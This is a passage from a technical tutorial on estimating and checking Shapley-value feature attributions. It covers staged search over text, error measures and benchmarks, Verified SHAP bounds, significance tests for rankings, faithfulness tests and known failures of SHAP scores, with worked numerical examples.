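We can also search a long text in stages. For example, a document might have ten paragraphs, each with ten sentences of 20 words. We can score the ten paragraphs exactly with 1,024 calls, keep the best two, score their 20 sentences, and split only the best three sentences into words. No stage has more than 60 players, although the document has 2,000 words. Kang and colleagues cite two earlier methods of this kind, by Enouen and others (2023) and Paes and others (2024), and note that neither explicitly computes interactions.

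The search can't undo a wrong decision made at an early stage. Opposite effects inside a paragraph can cancel, and the search then never tests the paragraph's sentences. If the search tests paragraphs by removing one at a time, it can also discard two paragraphs that contain the same fact, because removing either one leaves the fact in the other, as with the two values in "1 OR 1".

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a staged search to agents, which are language models that act through tools and keep a memory. They first replay the history one step at a time and measure how much each message, tool result or memory raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. These gains are marginal contributions in just one order, the order of events. In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3 would give scores of 2, 6 and 3 instead of the Shapley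 values 6, 4 and 1. When an action depends on two messages together, the later one gets all the credit for the combination. These scores are therefore suitable for finding when the action became likely, but not for finding everything it depended on.

Next they score the sentences inside the most influential steps. A sentence's score adds the drop in log-probability when the sentence is removed to the difference between the sentence alone and the full context. With a for the action, C for the context and s for the sentence, the full-context terms cancel:

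$$\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s)+\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s)$$

This score ranks sentences in the same order as the average of what each one adds to an empty context and what it adds to all the others. This takes only two calls per sentence but misses what a sentence adds when only some of the others are present. If any two of three sentences are enough to trigger the action, each one adds nothing alone and nothing when the other two are present, so all three rank the same as an irrelevant sentence.

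Qian and colleagues tried this on eight agent histories they constructed with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a frugal financial assistant recommended a $1,000 chair. The replay pointed to an earlier message in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and made money from it. That explanation is plausible, but eight constructed cases can't show how often the method would miss a cause in ordinary use.

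The best size for the pieces depends on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of attribution in conversations with agents, compared sentences with words on 20 conversations, again with a Llama 3.1 model. Averaging attention weights mostly worked better with sentences, while scoring random subsamples of the context worked better with words, which raised recall of the true sources by 0.28 on one dataset. Smaller pieces give a sampler finer control over what it includes, but they also increase the number of possible interactions. If an answer is likely to depend on a combination of pieces, one can split the text no further than sentences and run ProxySPEX on those in the selected paragraphs.

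## Checking that an estimate is close to the true score

To measure an estimator's error, we need the true scores that full enumeration would give for the same value function. Researchers get these from games that are small, artificial or easy to solve exactly. A method published in 2026 adds guaranteed bounds for some neural networks. Someone explaining one prediction of a large model usually has no true scores and has to judge an estimate by how much it changes when the computation is repeated.

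### Where true scores come from

Enumeration is the most reliable reference because it works for any model and any removal scheme. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) uses it to check permutation sampling on a game with seven players and 128 coalitions. With 3,000 random orders, the largest error in any player's score was typically 0.00086. Such a small game doesn't need 3,000 orders, but the comparison shows that the sampling code works. Users of a large model can run a similar test by merging its features into 12 groups, enumerating the 4,096 coalitions of groups, and running their estimator on the grouped game. This test catches programming errors, but the full game may be harder to estimate.

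For larger games, researchers can choose the Möbius coefficients and calculate the scores from them. They usually add together unanimity games, each of which contributes a fixed amount when every member of some set is present. The running example adds 2 for {1}, 6 for {1,2} and 3 for {1,2,3}. Games built this way can have any number of players, but real models may not resemble them.

Tree models let us check estimates against true scores in large games with realistic data, but the estimator and the tree algorithm must remove features in the same way. In the earlier two-feature tree, the path-dependent scores were 0.45 and 0.15, while marginal removal gave 0.3 for each feature. A perfect marginal estimate checked against the path-dependent scores would appear to be off by 0.15 on both features.

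Some studies use another approximation as the reference. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses an independent estimate with 4,000 evaluations per player, or 200,000 for a game with 50 players. That reference has its own error, so it isn't reliable for ranking methods more accurate than it is. For games whose players are data points, *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) uses a formula for the leading term of a player's score as the number of players grows. Its test uses synthetic data, for which the quantities in the formula are known exactly.

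### The shapiq benchmark

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) published a benchmark of 100 games along with the *shapiq* software library. The benchmark stores true scores for 2,042 configurations, counting repetitions with different inputs or random seeds. Some games explain a prediction, a model's loss or its uncertainty. In others, the players are training examples or the members of an ensemble of models.

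For games with at most 16 players, the benchmark stores the value of every coalition, so researchers can test a new estimator without running the original model. Computing these values took about 240 hours of processor time. Only 16 of the 100 games are larger. Twelve are sums of unanimity games with 30 or 50 players, and four are tree models with 30 features. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about estimation errors for neural networks with many features.

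Muschalik and colleagues ran 14 estimators at a range of budgets and found that the best one depended on the application. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP-IQ did best at explaining individual predictions and their uncertainty. SVARM and SVARM-IQ, which average coalitions of each size separately, did best when the players were training data or ensemble members. This makes sense because a model trained on more data usually performs better, so a coalition's value is closely related to its size. The data-valuation games also had more high-order interactions, which make regression less accurate.

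The benchmark's original ranking is out of date because its 14 estimators don't include Leverage SHAP, OddSHAP or ProxySHAP. Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, which extend the benchmark.

### How to measure the error

With true scores φ and estimates φ̂ for n features, the two most common measures are

$$\text{mean squared error}=\frac1n\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2,\qquad \text{relative squared error}=\frac{\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}$$

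If the model's output changes from dollars to cents, the mean squared error grows 10,000-fold, while the relative error stays the same. Relative error is therefore better for comparing errors across games, but it becomes very large when the true scores are close to zero.

Other measures consider only the ranking. Precision at k is the share of the estimated top k features that belong in the true top k. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If d is the difference between a feature's true and estimated ranks, it equals

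$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

The true scores in the running example are 6, 4 and 1. Here are three possible estimates:

| Estimate | Mean squared error | Relative squared error | Precision at 1 | Precision at 2 | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9, 5.1, 1 | 0.81 | 0.046 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
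| 6, 2.4, 2.6 | 1.71 | 0.097 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9, 2, 0 | 4.67 | 0.264 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate with the smallest squared error ranks the wrong feature first, while the estimate with the largest squared error ranks every feature correctly. Which estimate is better depends on whether the reader will use the values of the scores or only their order.

An estimate can also have a small relative error but be far off for a minor feature. The estimate 6, 4.5 and 0.5 has a relative squared error of 0.009, but it gives feature 3 half its true score. Precision should be compared with the result of random guessing. For the California housing games, which have eight features, picking five at random gives an average precision at 5 of 0.625.

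The average error over many runs can be misleading, because a user usually does only one run. Musco and Witter ran Leverage SHAP 100 times on census data with ten evaluations per feature. The median relative squared error was 0.0010, but a few bad runs raised the mean to 0.0042, which was higher than the error in three quarters of the runs.

### Verified SHAP: an interval that must contain the score

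Boetius and colleagues obtain true scores for neural networks without evaluating every coalition. Their method, Verified SHAP, divides the coalitions into branches. A branch requires some features to be present and others to be absent, and leaves the rest undecided. If we can bound a feature's marginal contribution for all the coalitions in each branch, the weighted bounds add up to an interval for its Shapley value:

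$$\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\underline\Delta_B\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\overline\Delta_B,\qquad \Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

Here s is the number of other features fixed as present or absent in the branch, and r is the number of those that must be present. The weight Λ is the total Shapley weight of the coalitions in the branch.

For feature 1 in the running example, the calculation with the tightest possible bounds is:

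| Branches | Weight × range of contributions | Interval for the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All coalitions | 1 × [2, 11] | 2 to 11 |
| Feature 2 absent; feature 2 present | ½ × [2, 2] + ½ × [8, 11] | 5 to 6.5 |
| Feature 2 absent; only 2 present; 2 and 3 present | ½ × 2 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅓ × 11 | exactly 6 |

The branch without feature 2 does not need to be split further, because feature 1 adds 2 to the value whether or not feature 3 is present. In a large game, one such branch can cover billions of coalitions.

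The bounds come from neural network verification, the study of how to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region. Each undecided feature gets a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and the method calculates the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. Suppose a and b are the mask values of two undecided features, one unit outputs max(0, 3a − 2b), and another outputs 3a. Both outputs lie between 0 and 3. If the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −3 to 3. The true range is narrower, from −2 to 0, because both outputs depend on a.

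Verified SHAP reduces this problem by passing linear functions through the network instead of plain intervals. This makes the bounds exact for a linear model without splitting. A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space, so splitting can produce branches on which the bounds are exact. The method splits the branches that add most to the width of the interval, and uses the same branches for all features.

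### How far Verified SHAP reaches

Boetius and colleagues explained ten predictions for each of several tabular datasets, using marginal removal with 100 background rows. The table shows median times on one GPU. "Within 10%" means every score is known to within plus or minus 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
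| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | — | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | — | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobiles | 25 | — | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | — | 37 s | 322 s | — |
| Breast cancer | 30 | — | 49 s | 322 s | — |
| Annealing | 38 | — | 269 s | — | — |
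| Sonar | 60 | — | 13 s | — | — |

Verified SHAP's advantage over enumeration in computing exact scores may be smaller than it looks. Enumeration ran out of memory above 20 features, but processing the coalitions in batches could avoid this. Enumeration took 9 seconds at 20 features. If that time doubled with each added feature, it would take about 36 seconds at 22 features and five minutes at 25, close to Verified SHAP's times. Verified SHAP's bounds for 27 to 60 features are the clearer advance.

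Even so, 10% is a wide margin when 60 features share the output, since many of their scores are probably smaller than that. The method also failed to find tight bounds for three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. Users can often detect such cases early, because the width of the initial interval strongly predicts how many branches the method will need.

In its most impressive result, Verified SHAP took 34 seconds to find the exact scores for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, which has more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. This was possible because the output was the same for huge numbers of coalitions. The baseline was an all-zero image, and zero is the background colour in these images, so removing an empty patch changes nothing. A photograph would have far fewer such patches.

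The tabular networks were also small. The main mushroom network had one hidden layer of eight units, and the sonar network had two layers of 32. On the mushroom data, the time to compute exact scores grew only in proportion to the network's size, up to 32,768 hidden units, but these networks probably learned similar functions. The type of unit mattered more: exact scores took 670 seconds with tanh units and 25 seconds with ReLU.

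### What the exact scores revealed about estimators

With these exact scores, Boetius and colleagues could test estimators on neural networks with more than 20 features. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been on tree models. The tree proxy with a correction did well on some datasets and badly on others. This weakness may not have shown up in its earlier tests on random forests. A linear proxy with the same correction was about as accurate as Leverage SHAP.

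Even at the largest sample sizes that fit in GPU memory, none of the estimators matched the accuracy of Verified SHAP. But a single estimate was much faster. On the mushroom data, a KernelSHAP run at the largest sample size took about 3.5 seconds on average (346 seconds for 100 runs), while the exact scores took 25 seconds. An estimator is the better choice if an error of known size is acceptable.

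### Why a correct total proves little

Without true scores, the easiest check is whether the estimated scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. All three estimates in the error table pass this check, since the scores in each add up to 11.

Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP always pass the check that the scores add up correctly, because they force the sum to equal the value of the full input minus the value of the empty input. The scores would still pass if we replaced every other sampled coalition's value with a random number.

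The check is more useful for methods that don't force the scores to add up to the correct total, such as sample reuse or an uncorrected proxy model. If the total is off by g, at least one of the n scores is off by at least g/n. In the running example, the proxy that missed the three-way effect gave scores of 5, 3 and 0. Their total is 3 too low, so at least one score must be off by at least 1, and all three are off by exactly 1.

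*QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the largest error in the total to check its algorithm on models too large for a separate reference, although this check can miss errors that cancel out.

### New seeds and larger budgets

Repeating the computation with a new random seed shows how much the scores depend on the sampled coalitions. If v is an average over background rows, the new run should also draw new rows. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) divided features into quartiles by importance and compared the rankings from different background samples. The features in each quartile stayed largely the same, with an overlap of about 0.9 out of 1, but their order was much less stable, scoring 0.644 out of 1 even with 1,000 background rows. The top and bottom quartiles were more stable than the middle ones.

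Rankings averaged over many predictions can become stable sooner. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared rankings based on 50, 100 and 300 observations with a reference based on up to 600, and found that even the small samples gave stable results in its setting.

Doubling the budget also gives a rough error estimate. If we average m independent contributions and then add another m, the typical change in the average equals the standard error of the new estimate. For example, if a score moves from 5.2 to 5.5, an error of about 0.3 is plausible, although a single small change could be luck.

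For permutation sampling, we can calculate the standard error from a single run by dividing the standard deviation of a feature's contributions by the square root of the number of orders. If each order is paired with its reverse, the calculation should use the pair averages. KernelSHAP needs a different formula, which Ian Covert and Su-In Lee introduced in 2020.

All these checks measure random variation, so they can miss a bias that every run shares. For example, an uncorrected proxy might return the same biased scores of 5, 3 and 0 with every seed. A larger budget may reveal the bias if it lets the proxy learn the missing interaction.

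### A ranking that flips between seeds

Suppose we estimate the scores in the running example from ten random orders, then repeat this with another seed:

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Times drawn, seed A | Times drawn, seed B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
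| 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Seed A gives scores of 6.8, 3.3 and 0.9, so feature 1 ranks first. Seed B gives 4.4, 5.7 and 0.9, so feature 2 ranks first. Both sets add up to 11.

With ten orders, feature 2 ranks above feature 1 in about 22% of runs, so two runs disagree on which feature ranks higher about a third of the time. With 100 orders, feature 2 ranks higher in less than 1% of runs.

To check whether one run is enough to rank the two features, we should calculate the difference between their contributions in each order, then the average difference and its standard error. The average difference is 3.5 with a standard error of 2.7 for seed A, and −1.3 with a standard error of 2.5 for seed B, so we can't tell from either run which feature is more important.

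Separate error bars for the two features would understate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. With ten orders, each score has a true standard error of 1.3, and the difference has a standard error of 2.6, compared with 1.8 if the scores were independent. It is larger because whichever feature is added later gets the credit for their joint effect, so one score tends to be too high when the other is too low.

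### Testing whether the top features are settled

With many features, comparing every pair requires a large correction for multiple tests. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid this by testing ranks from the top down. They first test whether the highest-scoring feature has a higher true score than all the others, allowing for the possibility that luck helped it come first. If it passes, they test the next feature against those below it, and stop at the first failure. With a 10% error rate, the ranks that pass are all correct with at least 90% probability. A similar test checks which features belong in the top K without checking their order.

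When two groups have close scores at the top of the ranking and equal standard errors, the test reduces to the ordinary two-sided test of their difference. For seed A, the p-value is about 0.19, so the test doesn't establish which group ranks first at the 10% level.

The tests assume that the estimated scores are independent, which is true if the method samples separate coalitions for each feature. Goldwasser and Hooker found that the tests also worked with KernelSHAP, where the scores can be mildly correlated. In the running example, the estimated scores of features 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.94, so it is safer to use the differences within each order.

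Adding samples until the test passes makes the stated error rate too low, because each repeat of the test is another opportunity for a clear-looking winner to appear by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a sequential test that accounts for repeated testing. Their other algorithm calculates how many more samples the unclear pairs need.

More sampling can't separate features whose true scores are equal. In the seven-player game from *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, two players have identical scores, so any estimate that ranks one above the other does so by chance. Users should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and report two features as tied when every plausible difference between their scores is smaller than that.

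## Checking that the scores describe the model

Even exact Shapley scores can describe the model poorly. A reader may want to use them to predict what happens when features are missing, find the features that matter most, or decide which input to change. Each use has its own tests, and scores that pass one test can fail another.

### Predicting the output for random subsets

The most common test compares v(S) with the value v̂(S) that the scores predict, which is v(∅) plus all the scores inside S. With v̄ for the average of v over the coalitions in the test, the measure is

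$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\hat v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2}$$

A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. In large games the sums run over random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2. The running example has only eight coalitions, so we can use them all:

| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average output every time | 126.9 | 0 |
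| Shapley values (6, 4, 1) | 87 | 0.31 |
| Shapley values plus the best constant | 31.9 | 0.75 |
| Banzhaf values plus the best constant | 31.5 | 0.75 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 3 | 0.98 |
| k-SII or Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1.5 | 0.99 |

Adding pair scores raises R² from 0.31 to 0.99, but much of that gain does not come from interactions between pairs. Predictions from the Shapley values must equal 0 for the empty input and 11 for the full one, which in this game makes them too high for almost every input in between. Subtracting 2.6 from every prediction raises R² to 0.75 without adding any interaction. The Banzhaf values with their best constant give the best additive fit when all coalitions count equally, so the pairs add about 0.24.

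This mismatch grows with the number of features. With 20 features, 74% of uniform masks keep between 8 and 12 of them. KernelSHAP gives 30% of its weight to masks that keep one feature or all but one, but only one in 26,000 uniform masks does so. The scores that fit best under Shapley weighting can therefore fit very badly under uniform masks. For example, if a model outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature has an exact Shapley value of 1/3, and the R² under uniform masks is −0.90. Butler and colleagues compare ProxySPEX with the LASSO rather than SHAP, and they cite SHAP's negative R² values as the reason.

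A low R² means that a list of single scores leaves out much of the model's behaviour, not that the scores are wrong. The three games in the first section all have Shapley values of 6, 4 and 1, but their R² values are 0.31, 1 and 0.71. A high R² shows that the explanation predicts the model's output well on half-empty inputs, which may be unlike anything the model receives in use. The full input, which we set out to explain, is only one of the 2ⁿ coalitions and barely affects R².

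### Removing the top features

Another test checks whether an explanation can find the r features whose removal changes the output most. Kang and colleagues use the explanation to choose a set R of r features, then remove it from the real model:

$$\mathrm{Rem}(r)=\frac{|v(N)-v(N\setminus R)|}{|v(N)|},\qquad R=\arg\max_{|R|=r}\big|\hat v(N)-\hat v(N\setminus R)\big|$$

Suppose a model adds 3 if feature A or its duplicate A′ is present, and 2 if feature B is present. The Shapley values are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for A′ and 2 for B. For r = 2, removing the features with the highest values means removing B and one of the duplicates, which lowers the output from 5 to 3, a drop of 40%. An order-2 explanation includes an interaction of −3 between the duplicates, so it correctly predicts that removing both of them lowers the output more, from 5 to 2, a drop of 60%.

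For a single-feature explanation, finding R only takes sorting. With interactions, finding R requires a search over combinations of features, which Butler and colleagues solve as an integer linear programme. The features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than those chosen with single-feature methods.

A large drop shows that the selected features were jointly necessary for this output, under this way of removing them. It does not validate the size of any individual score, and an explanation can do well with r = 10 even if it ranks the ten features in the wrong order. The formula can also mislead, because the absolute value counts a rise in the output as a success, and dividing by |v(N)| makes the result very large when the output is a log-odds score close to zero.

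### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion tests measure the model's output after each step of adding or removing features. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features from the highest score to the lowest. If the order is good, the output should rise early. A deletion test starts from the full input and removes features in the same order, so a good order should make the output fall early. Petsiuk and others used both tests in 2018 to compare explanations of image classifiers. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) worked out what is measured by the curves that plot the output against the number of features added or removed.

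If S_j is the coalition after j steps, the area under the insertion curve is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_{j=0}^{n}v(S_j)=(n+1)\,v(\emptyset)+\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}\big(n+1-\mathrm{last}(T)\big)\,m(T)$$

where last(T) is the position of the last member of T to arrive. A Möbius coefficient counts only from the moment its set is complete. In the running example the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 0, 2, 8 and 11, so the area is 21. The formula gives the same total, 3 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 3.

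Hama and colleagues prefer to subtract the area under a straight line between the end points, because a regression model's output doesn't usually start near zero. Here that area is 22, so even the best order scores −1, and an average random order scores −7. These scores are negative because a positive interaction adds nothing to the curve until its last member is inserted, whatever the order. Deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 gives 11, 0, 0 and 0, a total of 11, which is 11 less than the area under the line. Hama and colleagues prove that the insertion and deletion results, measured this way, add up to zero on average for random orders, with or without interactions, so the sum of −1 and 11, which is 10, is easier to interpret than either number alone.

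Exact Shapley values don't always give the best insertion order. For example, suppose three features are worth 3, 2 and 1 alone, with an interaction of −1.5 between the first two. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting them from highest to lowest gives an area of 11, while inserting feature 3 second gives 11.5, because it delays the negative interaction. An estimator could therefore do better than the exact values on this test by making an error. Hama and colleagues show that this can't happen if the model is an increasing function of an additive one, as logistic regression is.

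The partly filled inputs are also a problem, because they can reward an explanation for describing behaviour that may never occur in practice. Hama and colleagues trained a network to predict the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements of a particle collision. The masses in the data run from 2 to 110 GeV, but for one pair of events the area between the insertion curve and the line exceeded 150 GeV, because the network responded wildly to mixtures of the two events. The explanations got a very high score because they had correctly identified the features responsible for that response.

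### Tests that share the explanation's assumptions

All three tests have to remove features, and an explanation has an advantage if it removed them in the same way. In the copied-feature example, the marginal and conditional scores are both exact, but their R² depends on which removal scheme the test uses:

| Removal scheme in the test | Marginal scores (1, 0) | Conditional scores (½, ½) |
| --- | --- | --- |
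| Marginal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Each type of score does best when the test removes features the same way as the method used to compute the score. So if marginal scores beat conditional scores in a test that uses marginal removal, the result shows very little.

The experiments of Hama and colleagues contain a real case. They compared explanations of 2,000 collision events against different reference points. KernelSHAP and LIME both used the reference point. A third method, Input×Gradient, did not. It multiplies each feature by the model's slope at the explained input. The table shows the area between the insertion curve and the line, in GeV, so higher is better:

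| Reference point | KernelSHAP | LIME | Input×Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A similar event with a very different prediction | 18.5 | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| A random event | 30.4 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| The average of every feature | 23.5 | 11.9 | 21.6 |

Input×Gradient is far behind LIME in the first two rows but far ahead in the third. Hama and colleagues had rescaled the features to have an average of zero, so multiplying by a feature's value is the same as multiplying by its distance from the average. The method therefore happens to use the same reference point as the test in the third row, which probably explains much of the change.

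Testing with a different removal scheme doesn't solve the problem, since a failure might only mean that the explanation and the test measured different things. It seems better to choose a scheme that matches the intended use. If a user will edit one field of an application, the test should edit one field and leave the others unchanged.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids running the model on inputs unlike its training data. Hooker and others proposed it in 2019. The procedure replaces the top-ranked features of every example with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the altered data and measures the loss in accuracy:

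$$\mathrm{ROAR}(r)=\mathrm{loss}(\text{model retrained without the top } r)-\mathrm{loss}(\text{original model})$$

A sharp rise in error shows that the top features carried information that the rest of the data couldn't replace. This is a fact about the data and may not be true of the original model. In the copied-feature example, removing x1 doesn't raise the error, because the new model learns to use its copy, x2. The marginal explanation therefore fails the test even though it describes the original model perfectly.

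The pattern of removals can also make the results misleading. If the ranking selects different columns for different classes, the new model can use the positions of the blank columns to predict the class. Its accuracy then stays high even though the important values are gone.

When Hama and colleagues ran ROAR on the collision data and on house prices in Bangalore, removing between 10% and 100% of the features, the loss rose in nearly a straight line. The features ranked first mattered about as much as those ranked last. As a control, they ranked features by signed score, which puts strongly negative features at the bottom. This should have been clearly worse than ranking by absolute size, but it did nearly as well. Hama and colleagues suggest that perhaps neither explanation had found the important features, or that most features were replaceable. The second possibility is plausible for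 the collision data, where only 8 of the 16 measurements are independent, but a straight ROAR curve can't distinguish between the two.

### Planted interactions

With real models nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers sometimes build the answer in. They choose a function with known interactions and check what share of the planted sets appears among the explanation's top-ranked ones. If P is the collection of planted sets and E_k the explanation's top k, the recall is

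$$\mathrm{Recall}(k)=\frac{|P\cap E_k|}{|P|}$$

High recall shows that the method can find interactions of the planted kind and size. It is weak evidence that the method can find other kinds, and a designer can easily plant interactions that suit the method.

A test that expects to find the planted interaction in every prediction can mark a correct method wrong. Suppose the planted function is x1 × x2 and we explain the input (3, 2). With a baseline of (0, 0), the features are worth 0 alone and 6 together, so the interaction is 6. With a baseline of (1, 2), the function equals 2 when neither feature is taken from the input, 6 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 6 with both, so the interaction is 6 − 6 − 2 + 2 = 0. A method that reports no interaction here is right, because the second feature already has its baseline value.

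If the researcher plants the interaction in the training data instead of building it into the model, the trained model may not learn it. An explanation that leaves out the interaction could then be accurate. The researcher should check directly that the model's output changes as the planted rule requires before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

### Agreement with human labels

For the comparison with the sentences that people had marked in HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues used the formula

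$$\mathrm{Recovery}(r)=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{|H\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

where H is the set of marked sentences and S_i is the explanation's i-th strongest interaction. With three marked sentences out of 128, picking sentences at random would score about 2%.

The formula does not measure whether an explanation includes all the marked sentences. If people marked A, B and C, an explanation whose two strongest sets are {A} and {A, B} gets a perfect score for r = 2, even though neither set contains C. A more basic problem is that the labels describe how a person would answer the question, while a language model may have memorized the answer in training or may rely on a misleading cue. A faithful explanation would then not match the labels, and a method biased towards sensible-looking sentences would score higher. Such labels are most useful when there is separate evidence that the model uses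 the marked text, such as a change in its answer when someone edits a marked fact.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Only one of the 25 considered the raw numbers comparable between methods. Most cared about which features came top (84%), whether the signs matched (76%) and whether the top features came in the same order (72%).

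Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of features that two top-k lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{FA}_k=\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement requires it to have the same sign. The other measures combine these conditions or compare the order of features that the user selects.

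The overlapping game from the first section shows how little it takes to produce disagreement. Here are three ways of scoring its features, each computed exactly from the same v:

| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Effect when added to the empty input | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Effect when added last | 6 | 1 | −2 |

The Shapley values differ from both the first-step and the last-step effects, though none of these scores is wrong. For k = 2, the Shapley values and the first-step effects both rank features 1 and 2 highest by size, but in opposite order, so their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0. The Shapley values and the last-step effects share only feature 1 among their top two, and they give feature 3 opposite signs.

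Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The same measures work for interaction scores if we compare sets instead of features. In the three-feature majority game, order-2 k-SII gives nonzero scores only to the single features, and Shapley–Taylor only to the pairs. Their top three sets therefore have zero agreement, although both explanations are exact and use the same value function. Reporting interactions can thus add a source of disagreement.

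*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much they disagree. This may be useful when several teams have to work from one explanation. But most methods agree on a linear model, so more agreement might just mean that the model has become simpler. The training method also doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

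Some disagreement comes from the data, because equally accurate models can rely on either of two strongly correlated features. A ranking that stays the same across these models must misdescribe at least one of them or leave the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (without ties) in this situation. This matters most to people who retrain a model every month and expect the explanations to stay the same, since a faithful ranking is still possible for a single fixed model.

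### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

A stronger objection is that exact Shapley scores can rank features in the wrong order. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) judge importance by logic instead of averages. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

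The example has four features, x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), for which the output is 0. Fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this output, and no smaller set does. Feature 1 is not in this set, so it is irrelevant, and changing it alone leaves the output at 0.

For the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang average the output over all inputs that match the kept features:

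| Features kept at 0 | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3/16 |
| Feature 1 | 6/16 |
| One of features 2–4 | 4/16 |
| Feature 1 and one of the others | 8/16 |
| Two of features 2–4 | 4/16 |
| Feature 1 and two of the others | 8/16 |
| Features 2, 3 and 4, with or without feature 1 | 0 |

Feature 1 adds 3/16 to the empty coalition, 4/16 to any coalition of one or two others, and nothing to the coalition of all three others. Its Shapley value is (1/4)(3/16) + (1/4)(4/16) + (1/4)(4/16) = 0.172. The other three features score −0.120 each, so feature 1 has the largest score in absolute terms even though it is irrelevant.

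Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, though, which gives roughly one million predictions in total. The problem occurred in only 10% of these, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in 0.16%. These percentages also weight every function equally, although trained models are unlikely to be a random selection from them. A later paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that the problem can occur with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any even number of features from four upwards, an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero score while a relevant one scores zero.

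The disagreement is about what "important" should mean, not about the arithmetic. Learning that x1 is 0 doubles the chance that the model outputs 1, from 3/16 to 6/16, and a score based on average outputs ought to reflect that. The positive sign is also informative, because it means that feature 1 made this prediction of 0 less likely. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the appeal to signs because feature 1 plays no part in fixing the prediction or changing it. Both descriptions of the model are true, but a user who reads the largest score as "the main reason for this answer" would be badly misled.

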